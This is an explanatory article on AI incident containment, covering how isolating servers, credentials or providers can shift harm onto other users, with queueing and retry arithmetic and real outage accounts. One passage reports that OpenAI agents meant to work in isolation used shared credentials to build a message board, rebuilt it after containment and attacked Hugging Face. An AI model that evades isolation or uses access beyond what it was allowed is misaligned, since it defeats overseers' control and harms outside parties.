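# Whether isolating a failing AI deployment shifts harm onto other users or systems

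## What is containment, and when does it shift harm rather than stop it?

Containment is any step operators take during an incident to limit harm before they repair the fault. For an AI system, these steps range from withdrawing a single permission to shutting everything down. They can protect one group of users and hurt another, because many customers usually share an AI service's servers, accounts and data. Operators also often have to choose a step before they know what went wrong.

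Suppose a company runs an assistant for a cold store, a bakery and a lift-repair business. The assistant answers staff questions, sends temperature settings to the cold store's freezers and the bakery's proving rooms, and dispatches the lift firm's engineers. Then a wrong figure gets into its memory, and it starts setting freezers that should be at minus 18 degrees Celsius to minus 8. The company can block the tool that sends settings, suspend the cold store's account, revoke the credential (a digital key) that gives the assistant access to all three firms' equipment and records, or shut the service down.

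The company operates more than the model that writes the instructions. An AI deployment is a model in use, together with the servers, credentials, memory, tools and routing that let it serve users or act. (Routing is the software that decides which server or model handles a request.) In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) also counts sensors, cloud infrastructure and human users as parts, and warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Several of these parts are shared dependencies, meaning that two or more users or systems need them. The cold store and the bakery both need the settings tool, and all three firms need the credential and the servers.

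*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early account of containment for the most capable models, sorts the steps into restrictions on particular users, limits on how often anyone may use the model, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on uses (including which tools the model may call), and shutdown. Suspending the cold store is a restriction on a user, and blocking the settings tool is a restriction on a use. The list mostly concerns access to a model and does not include revoking a credential, which appears in newer advice on agents, AI systems that act through tools. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, recommends revoking the credentials that a misbehaving agent's connectors use, and disabling its tools or making them read-only. It also says containment should be reversible.

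NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the US standards agency's current guidance, describes containment as preventing an incident from expanding. It treats eradication, such as deleting malware or fixing the weakness that let an intruder in, as separate work that may follow. Isolation is a narrower term that means cutting a component's connections to others while leaving the component in place. Revoking the credential isolates the assistant from the three firms' equipment, but shutting the assistant down is not isolation because nothing is left running to isolate.

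Responders often can't tell which part of a failing AI deployment to isolate. In ordinary computing, they could stop or isolate a server, an account or part of a network. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), this worked because the structure of those systems was relatively fixed. An AI deployment connects models, data and outside services so tightly that responders may isolate too much or too little. The institute gives the example of an assistant that draws on a dataset containing personal information it should not disclose. If nobody can find and isolate the file with that information, the operator may have to shut down the whole system, including for people who use it for other purposes.

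### The comparison with no containment

Shifted harm is harm that a containment step causes to another user or system. If the company blocks the settings tool and the bakery's dough spoils, the loss is shifted harm provided the dough would have been fine with the tool left on.

This is a version of what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm, on which an act harms a person overall if and only if that person would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) puts the account into mathematical form. It compares the outcome of an action with that of a chosen default action, which in a drug trial might be a placebo. For containment, the natural default is to leave the faulty deployment running until engineers repair it.

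The choice of default matters because the people affected will tend to pick a different one. The bakery's manager will compare today with yesterday, when the tool worked. But if the wrong figure would also have reached the proving rooms and spoiled more dough than the block did, the bakery is better off than it would have been without the block, which therefore shifted no harm onto it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) reaches the same conclusion about a self-driving system that steers into a fence and injures a man who would have suffered worse injuries had it done nothing. If instead the fault would have cost the bakery $1,000 and the block costs it $3,000, the shifted harm is $2,000.

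Containment can also damage the system it contains. A NIST guide, published in 2012 and since replaced, describes a compromised machine on which a malicious process regularly pings another machine. When responders disconnect the compromised machine, the pings fail, and the process reacts by encrypting or overwriting the hard drive. The disconnection causes that loss, but the loss counts as shifted harm only if the drive held something that another user or system needed.

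### Harm that only looks shifted

After a containment step, people find damage in several places and may blame the step for all of it. But some of the damage had spread before the step, and some comes from the original fault, which the step failed to catch. Some may also come from an unrelated failure at the same time.

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart-home experiment that shows most of these separately, because the researchers could run the same incident with and without containment. Users queried a long-running assistant, and 30% of their requests switched a desk lamp. At the start, a planning agent gave the assistant a device schedule with a corrupted entry. Once the assistant had read it, every later answer and lamp command was tainted, meaning it rested on faulty data. A separate automation agent operated two other devices every five seconds and never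 read the schedule.

In one version, the alert came late, 15 seconds after the assistant had begun serving users. A median of seven tainted lamp commands had already gone out, and the comparison excludes them because no later step could recall them. Another 13 followed when the researchers did nothing, and the same number followed when they blocked the corrupted schedule at its source, because the assistant had already read it. Those 13 commands are missed harm, which the step neither caused nor prevented. When an early alert allowed the same step to be taken before the assistant had read the schedule, no tainted commands got through and all 45 answers stayed correct.

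Blocking every device after the late alert stopped the lamp commands, but it also cut the automation agent's healthy commands from ten to zero. The loss of those ten commands is shifted harm, because the automation agent had no part in the fault and worked normally in the runs without containment.

Containment shifts a harm only if it causes the harm to fall on someone else. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation used shared credentials for a software repository to build themselves a message board. Zhan and colleagues report that after the experiments were halted and the repository was wiped, newly started agents built another board within two days, and about 700 of them went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. The attack came after the containment and fell on an outside company, but it would count as shifted harm only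 if the halt or the wipe had brought it about. More likely, both steps failed to remove the cause.

A failure that follows a block may be unrelated to it. In the example of the three firms, suppose a disk in the lift firm's own database dies and stops its dispatching ten minutes after the company blocks the settings tool. Everyone suspects the block, but dispatching would have stopped anyway, so the block shifted nothing. A common cause is harder to recognise. One cloud outage might both corrupt the assistant's memory and stop the dispatching, without either failure causing the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this distinction for much larger disasters, noting that shared models or infrastructure can produce simultaneous failures, which assessors need to tell from failures that spread. The test is still whether dispatching would have kept running if the tool had been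 left on.

During a live incident, operators can't observe what happens both with and without containment. Richens and colleagues point out that determining what would have happened otherwise takes a causal model as well as outcome statistics. Operators rarely have a good model in the first hour, and Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* tells them to contain before they investigate, with at least one step they can carry out within 60 minutes whether or not they know the cause. At that point they can only predict whether containment will shift harm, and the quality of the prediction depends on whether they already know which users and systems share what. In the plan in *AI incident response plans*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, operators check for affected "upstream" and "downstream" dependencies in the stage after containment, which seems late if containment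 is what affects them.

### Net benefit

A containment step is worth taking when it prevents more harm than it causes. For each party, let L_none be its loss if the operator does nothing until the repair, and L_step its loss if the operator takes the step. Then, adding over all parties:

```
harm prevented        = sum of max(0, L_none - L_step)
harm caused to others = sum of max(0, L_step - L_none)
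net benefit           = harm prevented - harm caused to others
```

Each party's gains and losses count on one side only, either as harm prevented or as harm shifted. If suspending the cold store saves its stock but loses it a morning's bookings, the lost bookings reduce the total for harm prevented.

Suppose the repair will take five hours, and the faulty settings would spoil $4,000 of frozen stock each hour, or $20,000 in total. This total excludes stock that spoiled before the alert. Suspending the cold store stops new instructions, but settings already queued in the tool keep reaching the freezers for two hours, so $8,000 of stock still spoils. Blocking the tool also stops the queued settings, but ruins a $3,000 batch of dough. Revoking the credential also halts the lift firm's dispatching, which costs another $6,000. A shutdown also takes away the answers that staff at the bakery and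 the lift firm rely on, which adds $5,000.

| Step | Harm prevented | Harm caused to others | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the cold store | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| Block the settings tool | $20,000 | $3,000 | $17,000 |
| Revoke the shared credential | $20,000 | $9,000 | $11,000 |
| Shut down the service | $20,000 | $14,000 | $6,000 |

Blocking the tool is the best of the four options, even though it shifts harm onto the bakery. Suspending the cold store's account shifts no harm but does worse because it fails to prevent so much of the harm. All four options are better than doing nothing, so a positive net benefit is a weak reason to choose one when others are available. A fifth option, clearing only the cold store's queued settings while suspending its account, would save the full $20,000 without harming the other firms, if the tool allowed it.

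The net figure doesn't show how much harm a step causes along the way. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% with either drug, but half of the patients killed by the second drug, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated. The first drug kills no one. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected gain over the default always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm, so two actions can have the same expected gain but different expected harm.

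They therefore let a decision-maker give extra weight to harm caused, multiplying it by 1 + λ, where λ (lambda) measures aversion to causing harm. With λ at zero, the figures in the table don't change. Blocking the tool prevents $8,000 more harm than suspending the cold store does, but causes $3,000 of harm, so it remains the better choice until the weight reaches 8/3, or about 2.7. An operator who thinks ruining the bakery's dough is three times as bad as letting frozen stock of the same value spoil should suspend the cold store instead. The arithmetic can't determine which weight is right. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) scores the speed of containment separately from collateral impact in its rubric for judging AI agents that clean up after an incident, so an agent that deletes a whole directory of system programs to remove one bad file loses marks however fast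 it was.

Losses can validly be added across firms even when they tend to occur together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires that they be in the same units, cover the same period and not be counted twice. It also cautions that losses can change when systems interact, so estimates made for each system alone may be wrong. If the bakery and the lift firm both fall back on the same telephone helpline, each will probably lose more than it would have alone. It is also hard to put different harms in the same units. The $6,000 for the lift firm is a fair estimate for delayed repairs, but it doesn't measure the harm to a passenger who falls ill in a stuck lift. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a model shutdown may lead to loss of life.

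In real cases, the harm prevented is usually harder to measure than the harm shifted. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, citing a demonstrated way around their safeguards. The company could not sort its users by nationality and, as Perez recounts, withdrew both models from everyone; global access returned on July 1. The withdrawal shifted harm onto American users, who lost a service the order was not meant to take from them. What it prevented is much less clear, because the government disclosed no specific national-security finding and Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and that nobody had shown any harm.

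### Four routes

Harm can move from a failing AI deployment to other users or systems in four ways:

- Work moves to components that cannot carry it, and they slow down or fail, sometimes under a retry storm (many clients repeating failed requests at once).
- Tainted outputs remain in use after the operator has cut off the component that produced them.
- People lose a function they rely on, as the bakery does when the settings tool goes off.
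- Misusers whom one service has blocked move to another and do their damage there.

Much of the harm from tainted output is missed harm, as with the 13 lamp commands, because the output would have done the same damage without containment. It becomes shifted harm when containment makes things worse for whoever holds the output, for example when isolating the assistant also blocks the correction it would have sent an hour later. Distinguishing the two requires a provenance record, a log of which task read which output.

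## How can removing one part of an AI service overload the rest?

When operators isolate some of an AI service's servers, users keep sending as many requests as before. A load balancer, the software that spreads requests across servers, sends the isolated servers' share to the remaining servers. If those have enough spare capacity, users may not notice. Otherwise, even people whose requests were never sent to the faulty servers wait longer or get errors.

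Suppose an AI service has ten equal groups of servers. Each group can handle 100 requests a second and receives 80, for a total of 800. When one group starts giving faulty answers, the operators isolate it, and the other nine receive 88.9 each. If they isolate two groups, the other eight receive 100 each, which is all they can handle. If they isolate three, the other seven can handle only 700 of the 800 requests that arrive each second, so at least one request in eight has to wait or fail.

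Isolating k of n equal groups multiplies the load on each remaining group by n/(n − k). A large service is therefore no safer than a small one if it loses the same share of its servers. Isolating one group of four or 16 of 64 raises the load on each remaining group by a third.

### Waiting times

Delays grow well before the servers reach capacity, because requests arrive in bunches and have to queue. In the simplest queueing model, M/M/1, one server handles requests one at a time. Requests arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a second, and the server can complete an average of μ a second, with the time per request also varying at random. The mean time a request spends in the system, including the wait, is:

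```
W = 1 / (μ - λ)
```

Treating each group as one such server gives these figures:

| Groups isolated | Requests a second at each remaining group | Mean time in system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0.05 seconds |
| 1 | 88.9 | 0.09 seconds |
| 2 | 100 | grows without limit |
| 3 | 114.3 | grows without limit |

Isolating one group increases the load on the others by 11% but their delay by 80%. With three groups isolated, the queue at each of the other seven grows by about 14 requests a second, so after a minute a new request waits nearly nine seconds. With two isolated, the queues grow more slowly and erratically, but they have no tendency to shrink.

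Real AI servers handle many requests together, and some requests take far more work than others, so the formula shows the shape of the curve better than it predicts the actual wait in seconds. *LUMEN* (Cao, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulated a more realistic case, in which a service ran a large language model on four workers and one failed. Each worker was a complete copy of the model on its own chips. Until the failed worker came back, the mean wait for the start of an answer rose from 1.16 to 4.69 seconds, and the rest of each answer came out at a little over 60% of the normal speed.

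Only 2.7% of the requests in that period had been running on the failed worker. They waited 25.6 seconds on average because the surviving workers had to start them again from scratch. The other 97.3% waited 4.1 seconds on average, including 3.3 seconds of queueing. Because there were so many of them, they accounted for about four-fifths of all the added waiting on these figures. When a quarter of the workers failed, the slowdown was about as bad with 64 workers as with four, as the n/(n − k) rule would suggest.

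Cao and colleagues simulated a sudden failure, but operators who isolate a worker on purpose can often stop sending it new requests and let it finish the current ones, which spares the 2.7%. This doesn't help everyone else, because the service still loses that worker's capacity. If the worker's answers are dangerous, the operators can't wait for it to finish.

Cutting off a machine abruptly also destroys the working memory it holds for each request, known as the KV cache. In the experiments for *FailSafe* (2025), recomputing this memory after the loss of one chip took more than 20 seconds, and the resulting backlog delayed later requests. Some models are also split across machines in such a way that isolating one machine can briefly stop many healthy ones from working. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) describes a model in which one set of workers keeps track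 of each request and another set does part of the calculation for every layer of the model. If a worker in the first set fails, the second set sits idle until the failed worker's replacement has caught up.

### Retries

When a request fails, the software that sent it (the client) usually sends it again. If a share f of attempts fail and clients retry up to r times, all the original requests produce a first attempt, a share f produce a second, a share f² a third, and so on. The load is therefore multiplied by:

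```
1 + f + f² + ... + f^r
```

If half of all attempts fail and each request can be retried up to three times, each request leads to an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 attempts, so 800 requests a second become 1,500 attempts a second.

The failure share isn't fixed, because extra attempts make more attempts fail. Take the service with three groups isolated, and suppose the other seven complete 700 requests a second and reject everything else at no cost. The failure share then settles where completed attempts equal capacity:

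```
800 × (1 + f + f² + f³) × (1 - f) = 700
800 × (1 - f⁴)                    = 700
f                                 = 0.59
```

At that point the servers receive 1,727 attempts a second, about two and a half times what they can handle. In this idealised case the retries do users little harm, since seven in eight still get an answer, the same share as without retries. Retries become more harmful when failed attempts use up server time, for instance because a server is still working on a request that the client has stopped waiting for.

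In *RetryGuard*'s analysis (2025), the retry rate stays low while load is below capacity and jumps once load exceeds it. Delay and cost then grow rapidly with the number of retries allowed. Operators may therefore get little warning before isolating another group pushes the remaining ones past capacity.

Repeated connections can also disrupt products that were otherwise working. According to OpenAI (2026), a configuration change on June 2, 2026, made one internal service connect repeatedly to a component that several products shared, which used up capacity in the shared infrastructure. Some ChatGPT users couldn't log in, and some business customers waited longer for answers. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, wrongly rejected requests for exceeding usage limits because the component that supports those limits was no longer working properly. No containment step started this incident, but clients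 reconnecting after a hasty isolation could strain a shared component in the same way.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Reconnecting the isolated servers doesn't always end the overload. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) gave the name "metastable failure" to cases where a temporary event pushes a system into a bad state that then sustains itself. In a retry storm, the queue causes retries, which keep the queue from clearing.

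Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a single server that completed an average of ten requests a second and received 9.5. By the M/M/1 queueing formula, requests should take two seconds on average. Clients waited nine seconds before retrying, up to three times. The load then rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds. After it returned to 9.5, the queue stayed full for the remaining 600 seconds of the simulation.

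This server takes ten seconds to work through a queue of 100 requests. By the time it reaches a request, the client has timed out after nine seconds and sent another copy, so the server is always busy but does almost no useful work. Without retries, the same server would clear its queue after the surge. Alvaro and colleagues also showed that the server can recover if arrivals are limited to eight a second until the queue has emptied. This causes some harm because it turns away about 16% of requests, but the stuck server was failing nearly everyone.

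Their trigger was a surge in demand, but a loss of capacity can trigger the same failure. Isolating half of a service's servers puts about the same strain on the rest as doubling the number of users. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) count both as triggers in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. By their account, if retries can multiply the load by at most w and nothing else degrades the servers, neither trigger can cause a lasting failure as long as the system's normal load is below its capacity divided by w.

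In the ten-group service, three retries allow up to four attempts per request, so the safe load is 1,000/4, or 250 requests a second. The service normally receives 800. It can run at that load for years, but Huang and colleagues call this a vulnerable state. Whether isolating part of the service overloads the rest depends on how much capacity the operators remove and for how long.

Operators accept this because a service that always stayed below its safe load would need several times as many servers. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, which stores common answers and handles 90% of requests, lets the operator serve 3,000 a second. If the cache goes down, all 3,000 reach the database.

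How well a limit on retries protects a service is less clear. Huang and colleagues consider a cap of two retries useful because it limits the load to three times its original size, whereas without a cap no load is safe. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, point out that a cap doesn't remove the problem. Both are right, since a service with a cap of two is still vulnerable whenever its load exceeds a third of its capacity. Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace these failures to parts that destabilise one another while each tries to stabilise itself. For example, a client that resends a request to make sure of an answer also lengthens the server's queue. They recommend increasingly long pauses between retries or, better, having the server handle original requests before retries, which avoids the extra delay.

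A shorter queue can also help. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that could handle ten requests a second and normally received five. Its clients waited five seconds before retrying, up to five times. After a ten-minute surge, the server recovered if its queue was limited to 35 requests but never recovered if the limit was 150. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds to clear, which is less than the clients' five-second wait, while a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds. However, a server with a short queue turns away some requests during bursts it could otherwise have absorbed.

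Metastable failures are rare but account for many of the worst outages. Huang and colleagues found 22 at 11 organisations, mostly by reading hundreds of public incident reports. The 22 include at least four of the 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. In more than half, engineers had to cut the load directly, for example by refusing requests. The sample can't show how often containment triggered the failures, because companies publish reports mainly on severe incidents and many of those reports are vague. Isaacs and colleagues list an OpenAI outage among recent metastable failures.

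If a mistaken isolation puts a service into this state, the shifted harm continues after the operators reverse the isolation. They may have isolated two groups for only ten minutes and still face hours of errors with all ten groups back in service. This is one reason to bring clients back gradually after an outage.

### Cascades

So far the load balancer has spread the extra work evenly. If it instead sends all 80 of an isolated group's requests to one neighbour, that group receives 160 and fails. The next receives 240 and also fails. All ten groups go down one after another, although nine could have carried the whole load at 88.9 requests each.

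In 2002 Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, studied this kind of collapse in a general model. Every pair of points (nodes) in a network exchanges traffic along the shortest route between them, and a node's load is the number of routes that pass through it. Each node can carry a fixed margin above its initial load:

```
capacity = (1 + a) × initial load
```

When a node is removed, its traffic takes other routes. Any node this pushes above its capacity also fails, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded. In the ten-group service, a is 0.25.

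The damage depends largely on which node is removed. In networks of about 5,000 nodes where a few nodes carried most of the traffic, with a margin of 20% (a = 0.2), removing the most heavily loaded node shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Removing a random node usually did little, because most nodes carried little traffic. Networks in which every node had the same number of links didn't collapse even with a margin of 5%.

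These percentages don't apply to AI services, whose load balancers don't send traffic along shortest routes. But AI services have small components on which almost everything depends. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* describes maintenance that made two copies of one database fail together. The database belonged to a service that checks the identity of users and of OpenAI's own systems, and at the peak 75% of ChatGPT requests failed. Isolating a component like that will do far more damage than isolating a group of model servers, even if the component is a tiny part of the service.

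Removing more of a failing network sometimes saves the rest. In *Cascade control and defense in complex networks* (2004), Motter simulated an attack on the busiest 0.1% of nodes in a network where each node could carry 1.5 times its initial load. Without intervention, the cascade reduced the largest connected part of the network to about 6% of its original size. When he also removed a suitable share of the least busy nodes straight after the attack, about 60% of it stayed connected. The least busy nodes originate more traffic than they pass on for others, so removing them reduces the load on the nodes that keep the network connected.

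The defender has to make the extra removals before the overload spreads. If they remove too few nodes, the cascade continues, and if they remove more than about 40%, the removals themselves cause nearly all the damage. Motter calls the defence costless because it requires no new equipment. But in an AI service the removed nodes might be customers, and suspending them to save the rest would shift harm onto them. It is better to cut work that can wait, such as overnight document processing.

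### The AWS outage of October 2025

During an AWS outage on October 19 and 20, 2025, an automatic safety measure removed healthy capacity and made the outage worse. At 11:48 PM US Pacific time, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a software bug wiped the network address of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services in northern Virginia depend on. AWS restored the address by 2:25 AM.

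The next problem was in the system that manages the physical servers behind EC2, AWS's rented virtual machines. That system needs a current lease on each physical server before it can start new machines there. Many leases had expired during the outage, and when the system tried to renew them all, there were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, which added more attempts to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse. It also fits the description of a metastable failure, because it continued after the original fault was gone. Engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the managing servers at 4:14 AM, and the leases were back by 5:28 AM.

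New virtual machines could start again, but a backlog delayed the network settings they needed. The delay affected the Network Load Balancer, the AWS service that spreads customers' traffic over their machines. This service runs regular health checks and removes any part that fails them.

From 5:30 AM, some checks failed on healthy parts because the health-checking system had started using new machines before their network settings arrived. The same part would fail one check and pass the next, so the system kept removing it from service and restoring it. This overloaded the health-checking system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered automatic failover, which moved traffic away from whole availability zones, the separate groups of data centres within a region. Customers whose remaining capacity couldn't carry their traffic saw more connection errors.

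AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM engineers switched off automatic failover, all the healthy capacity came back into service, and the connection errors ended. They switched failover back on at 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered.

Meanwhile, the failed checks had hurt other services. They shut down machines behind Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, and AWS couldn't readily replace them while EC2 was still having problems. So AWS held back Lambda jobs that could wait to keep serving those that needed an immediate answer, broadly in line with Motter's model. Callers to businesses that used Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, heard busy tones or silence.

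Where the health checks were wrong, failover removed working capacity, so it prevented little harm and nearly all of its effect was to harm customers. AWS plans to add "velocity control", which limits how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger failover. In the ten-group service, a limit of one group would keep the other nine at 88.9 requests a second, no matter how many groups failed their checks.

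### Severe incidents at Microsoft

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, examined all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models for customers. Of these, 150 affected a single endpoint (an address at which customers reach a model) and six affected several. The researchers recorded one mitigation for each incident, the first that worked:

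| Mitigation | Incidents |
|---|---|
| No action, or monitoring only | 75 |
| Urgent change to code or settings | 44 |
| More capacity | 15 |
| Restart, or moving work to healthy machines | 14 |
| Sending traffic elsewhere | 7 |
| Deleting a deployment | 1 |

Ranganathan and colleagues take the figure of 150 as a sign of effective containment. It may be, but it measures how far each incident spread, not how much harm containment caused. Most of the faults may have been local from the start. In 75 incidents the operators took no corrective action that could have shifted harm. Only the 22 incidents in the last three rows of the table clearly involved taking something out of service or moving its work.

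The count could miss shifted harm even in those 22. The study covers only high-severity incidents, so a slowdown at a second endpoint caused by moving traffic might not have qualified. Many customers can also share one endpoint. In the simulation by Cao and colleagues, almost everyone harmed used the same service, and the Microsoft data would record such an incident as affecting one endpoint. To measure shifted harm, researchers would need waiting times and error rates for unaffected customers before and after each step, and an estimate of what would have happened without it.

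The study does show that the number of spare chips limits Microsoft's engineers when they move work off bad machines. Resource shortages were also a common cause of the incidents themselves, accounting for about 29% of failures in the software that runs the models, the largest category of incidents.

### Protections and their costs

A circuit breaker is software that stops sending requests to a component after repeated failures and tries it again after a pause. This protects the failing component from retries and keeps users from waiting for errors. But it also isolates components automatically, and it can isolate the wrong part of the service.

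That happened on February 21, 2026, at Sentry, which makes tools for finding software bugs. Dubey explains in *Seer fixes Seer* that Sentry's AI service in Europe sent requests to a Google model in several cloud regions. The service was using about 12% of the capacity it had reserved in one region and relied on whatever was free in the others. Its software temporarily blocklisted a region after six failures in a short time.

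When the Google model became intermittently unavailable, Sentry's software blocked the reserved region after six failures, although most requests to it were still succeeding. All the traffic moved to regions that couldn't handle it. They began refusing requests, so the software blocked them too, until none remained. Between 80% and 90% of requests for AI summaries of bugs failed. Sentry had a rule against ever blocking the reserved region, but had applied it only in the United States.

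A breaker that counts failures is also more likely to cut off a busy component than a quiet one. At 80 requests a second, a component that answers 99% of them correctly still produces six failures in under eight seconds. Measuring the share of requests that fail avoids this, but it takes more traffic to get a reliable rate. Sentry still had a good reason for its blocklist, because a failed request typically took two to four seconds to return an error, and one session with its debugging agent could involve 50 to 100 requests.

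Operators can instead divide the servers into separate pools, so that trouble in one pool can't take capacity from another. Suppose the ten groups are split into two pools of five, with each pool receiving 400 requests a second. If the operators isolate one group, the other four in its pool receive 100 each and have no slack left, while each group in the second pool still receives 80. With one shared pool, the nine remaining groups would have received 88.9 each, which is within their capacity. Separate pools therefore protect half the customers completely but leave the other half worse off than sharing would. Adding a sixth group to each pool would solve this, but it would require 20% more servers.

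The company also has to decide which customers get their own pool of servers. Ranganathan and colleagues report that separate endpoints for high-priority customers helped limit the reach of incidents and reduce refused requests. But other customers cannot use those reserved servers in an emergency.

Spare capacity protects everyone, but most of it sits idle on an ordinary day. With 12 groups, the service could lose two and each remaining group would handle only 80 requests a second. With a limit of three retries, the service would need more than 32 groups to rule out a metastable failure under Huang and colleagues' condition. Cutting the limit to one retry lowers that to just over 16, but more requests fail when the fault is brief. Some companies hold a contract with a second AI provider instead of keeping their own spare servers.

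AI companies don't always have enough servers even for normal demand, and spare servers help only if the load balancer sends work to them. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026) reports that on January 21, 2026, some users of that model had errors and slow answers for nearly an hour and a half because the company had allocated too little computing capacity to it. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) reports that nine days earlier, a settings mismatch had caused that model's load balancer to overload some servers while others had room.

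With a backup copy of each request's working memory, the surviving servers would not have to restart interrupted requests. But keeping full copies can exhaust a machine's memory and make the service less reliable, according to *GhostServe* (2026). Cao and colleagues keep one copy of each request's memory, on the worker they expect to have the least recovery work. In a test on four real workers, this and two other measures led to a 44% shorter mean wait for an answer to start than restarting requests from scratch. They set aside up to 160 gigabytes of memory on each worker for the copies.

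A limit on removals, like the one AWS plans, has a drawback only when several groups are faulty at once, because it then keeps some of them in service. That may be acceptable if the groups are just slow, but not if they are sending wrong temperatures to freezers. The operators can still isolate two faulty groups if they refuse some requests at the same time. Turning away 89 of the 800 requests a second leaves the other eight groups with 88.9 each, the same load as after isolating only one group. About 11% of requests fail, but the operators can choose which ones.

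## Does switching users to another AI provider protect them?

When an AI provider fails, companies that depend on it can switch their users to another one. This helps if the fault lies with the first provider and the second is running and has spare capacity. But the extra requests may slow the second provider down or force it to reject some of them, which would harm its existing customers.

Companies now face this choice often. Ookla, an internet-measurement firm, counted the days on which Americans reported more than ten times as many problems with an AI service as usual. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot together had six such days between January and March 2025, and 51 in the same months a year later. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, and ChatGPT for two. Complaints are a rough measure of downtime, because a service that gains users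 quickly can receive more complaints without failing more often.

### How a gateway switches providers

Companies usually automate the switch with a gateway, such as LiteLLM, Portkey or OpenRouter, which is software that sits between an application and several AI providers. The company lists its providers in order of preference, and the gateway sends each request to the first. If that provider doesn't answer in time, returns an error or rejects the request because the company has reached a usage limit, the gateway converts the request to the next provider's format and sends it there.

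The new model can continue a conversation only if it receives the earlier messages. Language models keep nothing from one request to the next, so applications normally send the whole conversation each time. If a lift engineer types "order the part I mentioned this morning", the new model needs this morning's messages to identify the part.

*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested failover with and without those messages. The researchers generated 150 artificial conversations in which the user states a fact, such as the name of a currency in a game, talks about other things, and then asks about the fact. An OpenAI model was the main provider. At the final question, the researchers simulated a failure and sent the request to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. They ran the whole set five times, for a total of 750 failovers. Claude recalled the fact in 744 of them (99.2%) when it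 received the full history, and in none when it received only the last message.

The zero was inevitable, because a model that has never seen the currency's name can't repeat it. The result matters only if real gateways discard the conversation history, and Pandey and Singh contradict themselves on whether they do. They call sending only the last message the industry standard, but they also write that LiteLLM forwards the identical request, that Portkey resends the same content, and that each request in OpenAI's usual format already contains the full conversation. If so, those gateways preserve the history too. Both researchers work for Metriqual, which has its own gateway, so they have an interest in the comparison.

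Users would lose their conversation history in the switch if the application leaves that history on the first provider's servers and sends only the newest message with a reference number, because the second provider can't look that number up.

The 99.2% result is believable but modest, since it shows that a 2024 model could recall one fact from a short chat. The 750 trials are also weaker evidence than 750 separate conversations would be, because every run repeated the same 150 conversations with the models set to vary their answers as little as possible. Sending the history added an average of 59 milliseconds to answers that took about six seconds, but these conversations were at most about three kilobytes of text, and an agent that has worked for hours may have far more to send.

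A store of everyone's conversations also creates a privacy risk. In an early version of the test system, all conversations shared one store, and when 100 ran at once, the substitute model received pieces of other conversations. The share of failovers that kept the right fact fell to about 28%. In a commercial gateway, the same bug could show one customer's data to another. Ordinary monitoring would miss it because every request still appears to succeed.

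### Room at the second provider

Suppose provider A normally receives 900 requests a second and then fails. Provider B can handle 500 and already receives 400 from its own customers. If a fifth of A's requests move to B, it receives 580 a second, and at least 80 of them have to wait or fail. Who loses out depends on how B chooses among them:

| | A's requests served, of 180 | B's own requests served, of 400 |
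|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | 0 | 400 |
| B treats all requests alike | 155 | 345 |
| B serves its own customers first | 100 | 400 |

If B treats all requests alike, its own customers lose 55 answers a second. This counts as shifted harm because switching providers is itself a containment step. The switch still does more good than harm, since A's users gain 155 answers a second, for a net gain of 100. The net gain can't exceed B's spare capacity, however many requests arrive. B can achieve the same net gain without shifting any harm onto its own customers if it serves them first.

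Providers can approximate this rule with rate limits, which cap how many requests each customer may send per minute. But if a company has only a small emergency account at B, most of its users may still get errors.

B's customers can face longer delays even when B has enough capacity for everyone. If only 90 requests a second move to B, it receives 490 a second. By the queueing formula used earlier for groups of servers, the average request then spends ten times as long in the system as before. Retries increase the load further.

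Users switching providers may have overloaded another AI service in June 2024. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that a surge in requests pushed the AI search service Perplexity over capacity while ChatGPT and Claude were down. The timing fits users moving from those two services, but the surge alone doesn't show where the requests came from.

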